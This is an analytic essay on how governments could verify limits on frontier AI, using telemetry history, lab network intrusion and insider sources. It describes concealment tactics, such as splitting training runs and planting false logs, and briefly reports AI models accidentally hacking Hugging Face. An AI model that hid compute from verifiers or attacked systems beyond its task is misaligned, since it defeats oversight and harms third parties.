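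A secret 1984 American report described one such exchange, according to *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985). A Soviet official asked which information the United States could not pick up. The Americans refused to answer because doing so would have revealed the limits of their equipment. The same official denied hiding data on the SS-25, but added that neither side was strictly obliged to follow a treaty that had never been ratified.

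The Federation of American Scientists thought Washington should name the channels anyway, because little was left to protect once the Soviet Union had blocked them. That is a good argument for naming channels that were already encrypted, but a full list might also have included channels that American analysts could still read.

They also disagreed about how much the encryption mattered. The Federation called telemetry a secondary source, because satellites, radars, ships and planes could verify most of the treaty without it. The secret report found no other normally available source for the data missing from the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20 tests. The Federation was probably right about the treaty as a whole, which mostly limited numbers of launchers and warheads. But it conceded that telemetry was important for determining throw-weight precisely, and the SS-25's throw-weight was in dispute.

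Some critics thought the United States had been naive from the start. Angelo Codevilla of the Hoover Institution told Gertz that the Americans had built their collection systems without seriously considering what the Soviet Union would do once it learned of them. The Soviets could encrypt their signals, or they could leave a channel open and use it to feed the Americans whatever Moscow wanted them to believe.

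President Ronald Reagan gave up the SALT II limits in 1986, citing the SS-25 and the encryption among Soviet violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### START I required each side to hand over its recordings

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in July 1991, avoided the problem by requiring access to nearly all telemetry. It banned most encryption of telemetry from ballistic missile tests and required each side to give the other magnetic tapes of all the telemetry the missile broadcast during a designated test, Bernard writes.

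The two governments no longer had to say which channels they needed. The tapes also covered the early part of the flight, which a distant listening post might miss. In return, the United States had to open its own tests to the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists had recommended a total ban on encryption in 1984, while noting that both countries' military establishments hated the idea.

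The exchange was easier to trust because each side could still monitor the other's tests itself. When its radars and satellites detected a test, it knew to expect a tape, which it could then compare with whatever its own stations had recorded.

### What an AI program emits

AI developers also give off signals. Their staff call and message one another, data centers exchange data, customers connect to models, and chips draw power. A collector may be able to read a communication's content, or may see only its metadata: who contacted whom, when, from where, and how much data they sent.

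| Signal | What content could show | What metadata or measurements could show | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff messages and calls | The size, purpose and schedule of a training run, and whether managers know it is forbidden | Which teams and sites work together, and when they are unusually busy | A product launch, or trouble with a permitted run |
| Traffic between data centers | Whether the sites are training one model together | Regular transfers of similar size | Backups and copies of databases |
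| Cloud and internet use | The data, code or models a customer stores | Rented capacity, large uploads and mass downloading of web pages | Search engines and ordinary AI services |
| Electrical load | Nothing, since power carries no message | The rough size of a site and the rhythm of its work | Other heavy computing |

Staff communications could reveal the most, because people discuss what they are doing and why. A few technical details might be enough to estimate the size of a training run. For most language models, the training computation in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of training tokens (pieces of text). If staff mentioned in an intercepted message a model with 2 trillion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens, the estimate would be 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (8 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

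That is just under the 10²⁷ FLOP limit used as an example earlier, and an error of 5% in either number could put it over. The analyst would also need to know whether the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction, and for them the total would greatly overstate the size of the run. An engineer might also be describing a plan that the laboratory later dropped. As with Brandwein's missiles, one wrong identification early on can make everything calculated from it wrong.

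Messages can also show intent. A message from a manager telling staff to keep a run off the declared list is much stronger evidence of a violation than a large electricity bill. But a government that suspects someone is listening can have staff discuss the project in person, or it can plant misleading messages, a danger Codevilla also saw in open telemetry channels.

Metadata reveals less about purpose than the content of messages does, but it is harder to avoid creating. If engineers at a civilian laboratory and a military institute start calling each other every day, analysts learn that something has changed. Large training runs often stop when hardware fails, so a burst of calls at night might mean that a large run is under way, but it could equally mean that a commercial chatbot has crashed.

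Traffic between data centers could point to a training run split across several sites. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters and send each other an update once an hour, using one byte per parameter. Each site sends a terabyte an hour, or about 2.2 gigabits per second on average. A large data center may have links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, so the updates could easily go unnoticed among its other traffic. Regular timing might reveal them, but the developer could spread each transfer over the whole hour.

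A developer that rents chips abroad is more exposed. It has to send data or code to the foreign site and usually brings the finished model back, which creates cross-border traffic, and the cloud company has records of the account. Collecting training data can also be visible, because a program that downloads much of the web has to contact other people's servers. However, many companies download web data in bulk for legitimate reasons, and a developer can use data that somebody else has already collected.

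Kimpson and colleagues found that total electricity use only weakly limits how much hidden computing is possible, but how that use varies over time may provide more information. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use can rise and fall together and drop sharply when the run stops. A public chatbot's power use tends to follow its users' waking hours. But one site can do both kinds of work, and batteries can smooth the load. Analysts would also need detailed measurements, which the site's operator or electricity supplier has but a foreign intelligence service usually doesn't.

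### Why telemetry is a poor model for AI

Soviet missiles radioed their test data to engineers because they were flying thousands of kilometers away. A training run also produces a stream of measurements, including how fast the model is improving, how hard the chips are working and which ones have failed. An analyst could learn a great deal from these measurements. But they can travel by cable to a screen in the same building, and even if engineers watch from elsewhere, their connection is normally encrypted. A collector would probably need access inside the network to see them.

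Encryption was also more suspicious in missile tests than it would be in AI development. Soviet missiles had sent important data unencrypted, so analysts noticed when it disappeared and had reason to ask why. Companies routinely encrypt their traffic to protect customers, trade secrets and passwords, so a laboratory that obeys every rule will encrypt as much as one that is cheating. An AI agreement that banned encryption that "impedes verification" would immediately run into the SALT II problem, and a complete ban would be unacceptable to almost every business that uses the same networks.

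Missile tests also gave collectors more chances than AI training does. Bennett counted about two dozen test flights for each new Soviet missile, from ranges the Americans already knew. If a station missed one flight, it could try again on the next. An AI developer may need only one full-size training run, and can do the smaller experiments beforehand on any suitable chips.

Governments could try to copy START I by exchanging records of large training runs. This might work for declared runs, if inspectors or trusted devices could check that the records were genuine. But if a state trained a model in secret, other governments would not know to ask for the records. Under START I, each side could see the other's missile tests from outside, so it knew when it was owed a tape.

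## Network intrusion: what each kind of access would show

A collector inside an AI developer's network could read training measurements that are never sent outside the building. It could also read old records, whereas a listening station usually cannot recover a signal it missed.

Developers keep their records on several systems. Engineers discuss their work in email and chat, keep their code in a repository, and start training jobs through a scheduler, the program that decides which chips run each job. Other systems hold bills, test results and the weights of finished models. An intruder who can read one of these systems can't necessarily read the others, and each system helps answer a different question about compliance.

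| System | Question it could answer | How soon the answer goes stale | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and chat | Do managers know about a forbidden project, and what do they intend? | Weeks, for plans and schedules | Staff exaggerate, joke and discuss plans that they later drop |
| Job scheduler | How many chips are working on one job, and for how long? | Days | One training run can appear as several unrelated jobs |
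| Billing records | How much computing has the developer paid for, and where? | One to three months | Customers pay for reserved chips even if nobody uses them |
| Code | Have researchers developed a forbidden method? | Weeks to months | Nobody may ever have used the code in a real model |
| Internal test results | What can the newest models do, including unreleased ones? | Weeks, or until the next version | Scores depend on the test, and many of the models are experiments |
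| Stored weights | Does a model exist, how large is it and what can it do? | When the developer finishes a newer model | The file doesn't show how much computing went into it |

The times are rough estimates. They apply mainly when the records show no forbidden run, because one could still start the following week. A record of a forbidden run is still evidence a year later.

### Schedulers and bills

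For a cap on training computation, the scheduler is probably the most useful system, because its log lists when each job started and stopped and how many chips it used. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a log shows 40,000 H100s working on one job for 60 days. At the 3.5 × 10^19 operations per chip per day assumed earlier, those 2.4 million chip-days come to about 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the limit. If engineers then trained the same model on the same chips for another 15 days under a new job name, the total would be about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the limit. An analyst who didn't connect the two jobs would report that the developer had complied.

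Developers also have innocent reasons to split runs, such as hardware failures and changes of settings. The analyst would need to know whether the second job started from the weights the first one saved. If the scheduler's log did not show this, the analyst might be able to find out from training code or staff messages.

Access to the scheduler also gives early warning. In the earlier example, a government needed to detect a 100-day run by day 40, and the scheduler's log would list the run from the first day. But the log covers only the chips its scheduler controls. A secret site would probably have its own scheduler on a separate network, so a collector with perfect access to the declared site could miss the secret one completely.

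Bills can help find such a site because they may show that a developer is renting chips from a cloud company the collector hadn't considered. They are less useful if a ministry pays for the covert project from its own budget.

### Messages, code and test results

With stored messages, unlike intercepted ones, the collector can read the earlier discussion and the replies, which makes it easier to tell whether a plan went ahead.

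Access to code matters most for verifying a ban on research. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that one training method can exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A collector who searched a laboratory's code might therefore find a forbidden method, but finding none wouldn't show that researchers had stopped working on one. The age of the find also matters, because some methods give their inventors an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

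Test results would be the most direct evidence of whether a developer is keeping to a cap on capability, especially for unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, for coding and other work. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. A foreign analyst with a list of test scores would have to work out which of these models anyone was using.

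A developer's records can be incomplete or wrong, and a collector who copied them perfectly would copy the gaps and mistakes too. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026), citing Anthropic's August risk report, noted that the company's offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has also published a safety report that corrected an earlier one.

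### Stored weights

The weights prove that a model exists, and the file size gives a rough count of its parameters. A 2-terabyte file holds a trillion parameters at two bytes each. If the model uses all of them for every token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and training it on 60 trillion takes about 3.6 × 10^26. Both runs produce a file of the same size, but only the second exceeds a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

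To learn what the model can do, the collector would have to copy and run it, which would mean stealing it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that someone who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. A state that copied a rival's model to check a limit on capability would then have that capability itself, and the rival would have little reason to believe that the state had only wanted to check.

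### Planted records

A developer that expects intruders can leave false records for them. RAND recommends decoy systems (honeypots) for laboratories that want to stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. For stronger protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest "canary traps", pieces of deliberate misinformation that help a laboratory trace a leak. These ordinary security measures could confuse a foreign government trying to verify an agreement. If a laboratory created a decoy folder about a secret training run to catch thieves, a collector might find it and report it as a violation.

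A cheating state would plant the opposite kind of record, such as a scheduler log that shows chips serving a chatbot while they are training a forbidden model. That would be harder to expose than an invented training run. A site training on 40,000 H100s should draw about 52 MW, so an analyst who knows that the site draws 5 MW can dismiss a log that shows such a run. But chips that are secretly training may draw about as much power as chips serving customers, although the load would vary differently over the day.

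False records are also harder to maintain across several systems. To deceive a collector who can read all of them, a state would have to make the log agree with the bills, the code and the messages of hundreds of employees. It would be simpler to move the secret project to a network the collector hasn't found and keep using the old one for legitimate work.

### What is publicly known about such intrusions

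The closest public case to verification by intrusion concerns Huawei, a Chinese company that makes telecommunications equipment and now AI chips. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters, citing internal NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military and learning how to spy on foreign customers who used Huawei's equipment. According to Der Spiegel, the agency obtained email and source code, and one document said it had more data than it knew what to do with. But the New York Times noted that the documents did not reveal whether Huawei was independent of the military, and the NSA has not said publicly that it found out.

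China has made its own accusations. In 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. They said the intruders had used NSA tools, worked American office hours and stopped for American holidays. This evidence is suggestive, but an impostor could copy the schedule, and some NSA tools had become public in 2016 and 2017. In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security said the Huawei intrusion had begun in 2009. In late 2024 China's national cyber emergency team accused an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations. None of these accusations concerned an AI laboratory.

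The best-known breach of an AI laboratory happened at OpenAI in early 2023. Citing two people familiar with the incident, the New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems and taken details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The case shows that an intruder can read a laboratory's messages without reaching its model weights, and that outsiders may not learn of a breach for more than a year.

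In a later incident at Anthropic, a few workers at outside contractors exploited a flaw to gain access to models they weren't supposed to use, according to The Next Web. These included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The incident involved neither a foreign state nor stolen weights. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, after the access had been open for several weeks.

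On July 21, 2026, former officials told the US House Intelligence Committee that China would use a range of intelligence methods to steal American AI technology. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. Defense One's account of the hearing, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), mentions no specific breach of a laboratory. In written testimony to the committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith of the Hudson Institute listed network intrusion among the main threats to AI laboratories, but the theft he described was committed by a Google engineer.

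Another House committee had heard similar warnings in June from David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that other witnesses urged restraint, arguing that broad measures against people of Chinese descent would harm American security. The warnings at these hearings rest mostly on China's motives and its past thefts of other technology, which make attempts on laboratories likely but aren't evidence that any particular attempt succeeded. The lack of public cases isn't very reassuring, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the most advanced state operations they knew of had almost never become public.

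In the most recent allegation, unnamed American officials told the New York Times in December 2026 that hackers tied to China were probably behind breaches at several government agencies, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, reports that the hackers used Artex, a tool that automates attacks with AI, which a Chinese engineer had released that summer for cyberdefence. The officials have not published their evidence, but SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, gave the newspaper research from a server that the hackers apparently rented. Reuters could not verify the report, and China has denied such charges in the past.

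Even the seriousness of the breach is uncertain. In its headline, the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* called the systems classified. But according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the officials said the CIA's system was unclassified and used for analysing open sources.

### Security levels for model weights

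RAND's 2024 study sets out five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers that a laboratory could probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the ones below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a protection added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
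| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on who can use the weights, and how |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND's level 4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while level 5 covers the few it considers most important. A government checking an agreement that its security depended on would probably count an operation against the rival's main laboratory among those few.

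RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. Some of its experts thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a more detailed standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

American laboratories are well short of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed on the record. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had already described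 state attackers with new chains of unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop them. The rating is in dispute, but Anthropic concedes that a capable state could probably get in.

These ratings cover American companies, so American analysts can learn little from them about how much they could see inside a Chinese laboratory.

### Better security also hides compliance

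The measures that stop a foreign government from stealing a model also stop it from finding out whether a laboratory is keeping an agreement. At the highest levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, staff would do sensitive research on isolated networks in shielded buildings. The laboratory would restrict their travel and bar them from working in more than one of the most sensitive areas, and it might house them on site. From outside, this would look much like a covert project. A rival that had been reading the laboratory's email would lose that access, and might also conclude that the laboratory had something new to hide.

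An agreement could lead companies to close their networks sooner. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's statement that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow development, which gives companies a reason to delay these measures. If an agreement capped what companies could build, speed would matter less, and they would lose less by closing their networks just when rival governments most wanted to see inside.

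A treaty could ban concealment that impedes verification, but a laboratory could always say it was protecting itself from thieves. To prove otherwise, the rival would have to reveal what it had been able to read before. The United States faced the same difficulty over Soviet telemetry.

Better security would hinder verification of a research ban more than verification of a cap on computation. Few people need to read a model's full weights, so a laboratory can restrict access to them without changing how it handles email, bills or scheduler logs. An analyst checking a cap on computation can learn more from those records than from the weights. Research methods are spread through code, documents and conversations, so a laboratory can protect them only by restricting access to the same material that would show whether it was obeying a research ban.

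A government that wants to reassure a rival with a laboratory's compliance records, such as training logs, would do better to hand them over in a form the rival can check than to have the laboratory leave them poorly protected for the rival to find. Criminals could use the same weakness, and a state with access might go on to sabotage the system, as the Stuxnet operation did at an Iranian enrichment plant. The rival would also have good reason to suspect that records so easy to find were decoys.

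### Whether AI hacking tools favor the collector

AI has made intrusion faster. American officials think it let the Artex hackers carry out several breaches in quick succession, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers shifting to "industrial-scale" use of AI. But a government that wants to verify an agreement needs quiet access that lasts for months. Constantin reports that Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, said users of such tools trade stealth and depth for speed. Artex also relies mostly on known flaws that the target hasn't fixed, so it should work less well against a laboratory that updates its software promptly.

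More capable models can find software flaws that nobody knew about. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the model found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same skills make it better at fixing them. This could hurt established intelligence services, whose quietest access often depends on flaws that only they know about, because a service may lose a source whenever a defender finds and fixes one. Leading laboratories can also use their newest models to find and fix flaws in their own networks before anyone else has those models.

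AI tools carry other risks for the collector. Artex relies on outside models, so the companies that run them may notice what its users are doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude for cyber operations, which the company disrupted. A government could avoid this by running its own model, but it might not be able to control it fully. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a verification operation, a rival could easily mistake such an accident for an attack.

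AI may help collectors most after they get into a network. The NSA had more Huawei data than it could handle, but a current model could read years of messages and match them to scheduler logs and bills. Defenders can use the same ability to search their own logs for intruders. For now, AI tools probably favor a collector who wants one quick look at a poorly defended supplier or ministry, and favor the defender when the collector has to stay hidden inside a leading laboratory for months. But almost all the public evidence comes from detected intrusions, so it could understate how well undetected ones work.

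## Agents, defectors and insiders

A scheduler log can show that 40,000 chips ran one job for two months, but not why anyone ordered it or what they planned to do with the result. People inside the program may know, and may also know about work that leaves almost no evidence for outsiders to detect, such as a few researchers testing a forbidden training method on eight chips.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best-known secret program that outsiders came to understand through insiders. Like AI research, it took place in ordinary-looking buildings. Smithson writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that satellite images reveal very little about such sites, and that telling peaceful work from military work is hardly easier from inside, because the same equipment can make medicines or weapons.

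### What the West suspected before 1989

The Soviet biological weapons program began in about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates its second generation to around 1972, when Soviet leaders decided to use genetic engineering to make better weapons. That year Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons. The Politburo then set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation, to hide the work. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites.

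Western governments were paying little attention. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and Davis, a former British intelligence officer, recalls that intelligence desks closed and specialists moved on. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts of the Sverdlovsk outbreak from four Soviet sources, according to Smithson. The most important was a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims, whose symptoms did not fit the official story. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that an accident at the military site had caused the outbreak. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public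 booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, later accused Moscow outright of keeping an offensive program.

Those sources could help show that an accident had happened, but they knew little about the program behind it. *Under the Microscope*, a study of declassified American documents, blames the underestimate mainly on the ambiguity of biological research, which can serve peaceful or military ends. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis said that by the mid-to-late 1980s British analysts firmly believed that a large offensive program existed. They had "quite a lot of the bones" but few details about weapons, and many academics were skeptical.

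### What Pasechnik and Alibek added

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked Britain for asylum during a visit to France. Davis, who helped debrief him, said the first message about the case made his heart sink. Analysts had been debating whether any Soviet biological weapons program was meant for the battlefield. Pasechnik told them that much of the program was strategic, meaning the use of plague and smallpox against whole populations. He also described a secret network across the Soviet Union that had run continuously since the early 1970s.

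By then the modern program was about 17 years old, and at its height it employed roughly 65,000 people. Smithson's account helps explain how so many kept the secret. Scientists worked in closed cities under constant KGB surveillance, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad. Many objected to the work but had no independent newspaper, court or politician to turn to.

Most of them also knew very little. The program had four levels of secrecy. Managers told scientists at the second level that their research was only for defense against American weapons. Scientists learned that it was offensive only at the third level. A defector from the second level could therefore have sincerely told Western officials that the program was defensive.

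The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow on May 14, 1990, about the Soviet biological weapons program. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translated Soviet documents which show that the cover-up continued. On May 15, Politburo member Lev Zaikov sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the program, and Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. Even a spy who read Gorbachev's mail might have been misled by part of the cover story.

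In January 1991 a British and American team visited four sites that Moscow presented as civilian. Their hosts had cleaned everything and used up time with long speeches. In one dark steel chamber, a colleague was handing a flashlight to Davis, one of the visitors, when a host grabbed it and would not let go for some minutes. The inner door was badly dented, which Davis took as a sign of explosive tests. The hosts said workmen had dented it with a hammer while making it fit. According to Hoffman, the visitors left more suspicious than before, but the hosts had admitted nothing.

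Ken Alibek, also known as Kanatjan Alibekov, was Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 until he defected to the United States in 1992 (PBS Frontline interviewed him in *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*). He had seen far more of the program than most of its staff, including the plans for using the weapons. Davis writes that after this second defection, Britain and the United States were certain enough of the program's continuation to challenge the new Russian government openly. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet program had broken the convention.

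Alibek, a former official, was more reliable on some points than others. In *Biohazard*, he describes stockpiles of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Smithson reports that the CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated the quantities. Western visitors later found enormous production capacity, including a factory at Stepnogorsk that could have made 300 tons of anthrax in ten months, but this capacity doesn't show how much was produced.

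Neither defector could say much about how the Soviet leadership had reached its decisions. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for this information, and learned some of what they did know from military colleagues in relaxed moments.

### Hussein Kamel and the chicken house

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs for long periods when he fled to Jordan in August 1995. The defection led United Nations inspectors to a huge cache of documents, but Kamel did not tell them where to look. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives the order of events:

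- On July 1 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological program but denied putting the agents into weapons.
- On August 7 Kamel left Baghdad.
- On August 17 Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and blamed Kamel for hiding the program.
- On August 20 an Iraqi general suggested that the inspectors stop at a farm on their way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house they found boxes holding well over half a million pages.

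The inspectors first interviewed Kamel two days later. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit* reports that their chairman, Rolf Ekeus, thought Baghdad had given in because of the defection. Iraqi officials could not know what Kamel would say, so they had reason to confess first and blame him. A defection can therefore lead a government to disclose evidence before anyone interviews the defector, if the government knows who has left and what that person knew.

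The inspectors noted that the archives of the defense ministry and of the military industry's headquarters were missing from the farm. According to PBS, the biological papers described only research and contained nothing about putting biological agents into weapons.

*Note for the File* (1995), the interview notes of UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq, shows how carefully investigators have to treat even an excellent source. Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, although it had kept blueprints and two missile launchers. Asked whether it had destroyed the biological weapons before or after inspections began, he said after, then a moment later said before. He agreed that there had been biological warheads but "very few", and when Ekeus suggested 25, he said yes. Iraq had given the same number five days earlier, so his agreement added little.

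Kamel was more useful when the inspectors showed him a document about Iraq's nuclear program that had reached them by fax. He called it a forgery full of mistakes, and they had already concluded the same. He also dismissed as a "joke" the claim that the documents had been hidden on his farm.

### How many people know about frontier AI

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher estimates that there are at most tens of thousands of relevant researchers. The low end of the estimate, in the thousands, counts only technical staff at the leading companies. Counting every software engineer and AI chip company employee would bring the total to tens of millions, but few of them could advance the frontier.

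Even tens of thousands of people would be fewer than worked on Soviet biological weapons, and a secret project would need only some of them. The comparison is rough because the Soviet figure includes technicians and engineers, and an AI project would also need people to build and run its data centers.

Scher ranks whistleblowers among the most effective ways to find a covert project, and among the easiest to start using. The draft treaty offers them asylum and protection, and he would add anonymous channels, asylum for their families, and large rewards. He models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government hiding an AI project would not be paying penalties, so the states that wanted the information would have to fund the rewards themselves. The rewards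 would also attract people selling false information.

Scher also suggests interviewing researchers regularly. The researchers' own government might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would expose a secret state project in front of a government official. Lie detection would help less than its accuracy suggests. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse elsewhere. Even if it were 98% accurate with both groups, testing 1,000 researchers, ten of whom were lying, would flag about 20 honest people along with all or nearly all of the liars, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be innocent.

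### Would a large secret project leak?

If each person in a project independently had a 1% chance per year of leaking convincing evidence, at least one leak within a year would be almost certain in a project of 1,000 people. In a project of 30, the chance would be about 26%.

The Soviet case shows the flaw in this, because at the same rate 65,000 people would have produced hundreds of disclosures a year. Most of them knew too little to disclose anything convincing, and the same guards, fears and travel bans held back nearly everyone. The number of people who understand a project's purpose and can reach an outsider matters much more than the total number who work on it.

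The American atomic bomb project suggests the opposite. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. It predicts that China would likewise learn about a secret American project to build AI as capable as the best human experts, even if the American public did not. That is reasonable for an open country whose companies hire from around the world. This precedent is weaker evidence about whether the United States would learn of a Chinese project, because Soviet spies had an easier time in wartime America than Western spies had in Soviet closed cities.

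AI researchers may be unusually willing to talk. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, writes that many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work because they worry about where the technology is going. He thinks some of them care far more about the danger AI poses than about which country is ahead. The 1,300 employees who called in July for the means to slow automated AI research said something similar in public. But they work openly for companies, and people who join a secret state project may have chosen it because they believe in it.

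A government can make contact harder by limiting foreign travel, since a trip abroad may be an insider's only safe chance to talk, as it was for Pasechnik. But such limits would be weak evidence of a violation, because a government might impose them to protect trade secrets.

Leaked information also has to convince people. If an engineer announced that a laboratory had secretly built a far more powerful model, many people would dismiss it as the usual exaggeration about AI. Documents, test results or a second witness from another part of the project would make the claim much more credible.

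### Delay, pressure and fabrication

Human sources usually work slowly. More than six months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the protest in Moscow, and another eight before the first visit. A developer could finish two 100-day training runs in the first period. An agent already in place could report a new run much sooner, but a government can't count on having one, and a volunteer may turn up years late or never.

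The case officer who receives the report may not understand it either. Mulligan argues that most case officers need basic training in AI, because otherwise they could hear something important and fail to pass it on. They would not need to be experts, since specialists at headquarters could judge the details.

When researchers work outside the country where they were born, that country may pressure them through relatives who still live there, while their employer or host government may suspect them because of where they come from. In June, witnesses warned Congress about broad measures against people of Chinese descent. Such measures could also leave a verifying government with fewer sources, because people who expect to be treated as suspects are less likely to come forward. If an intelligence service obtained testimony through threats, analysts would have to consider whether the source had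 said whatever would make the threats stop.

Other sources invent information, as the Iraqi informant known as Curveball did before the 2003 war. Language models have made this easier. Mulligan describes how a fabricator could feed a model real names, organisation charts and past reports and get back a consistent false story. Convincing fake photographs and documents used to require an intelligence agency's help, but now almost anyone can make them. An official with a plausible job title and no access to secrets could keep up such a story for a long time, so investigators need to test it against chip purchases, power use or records that the source did not supply.

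### When AI does the research

Mulligan's article was published in March 2026 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, but the views are Mulligan's own. Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more valuable, for three reasons. First, AI will make satellite analysis and other technical collection cheap enough for every government, so more of a government's advantage over its rivals will come from human sources. Second, AI will fill communications with convincing fakes, and governments will need people to tell which messages are real. Third, AI may make electronic communication so untrustworthy that spies return to meeting in person.

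The first reason matters less for verification than for espionage in general. A government checking an agreement wants to know whether its rival is complying, and cheap satellite analysis helps with that even if the rival has it too. The third concerns how agents communicate and doesn't add to what they know. The second reason is the strongest for verification. In Mulligan's example, a state hides each important phone call among ten fake ones. Interception can recover what people said in all eleven calls but not which one was real, while an agent might know that a call took place without knowing what was said. Together they could identify the real call and its contents. An insider could similarly help distinguish real scheduler logs from planted ones.

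But AI also makes it more dangerous to be a source. Mulligan expects cameras, drones and face recognition to let security services watch known intelligence officers continuously and search old recordings for their contacts. Each human source could become more valuable, but there could be fewer of them, which would make it harder for a government to verify an agreement.

Automated research could much further reduce the number of people who know an AI program's secrets. Mulligan concedes that intelligence from human sources as a whole loses value if fewer people have access to the secrets. The AI Futures Project expects that only a few teams, along with leaders and security staff, would know what a company's most advanced systems could do. AI systems doing the research could not defect while travelling abroad, and their operators could record everything the systems did and erase the systems'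 memories afterward.

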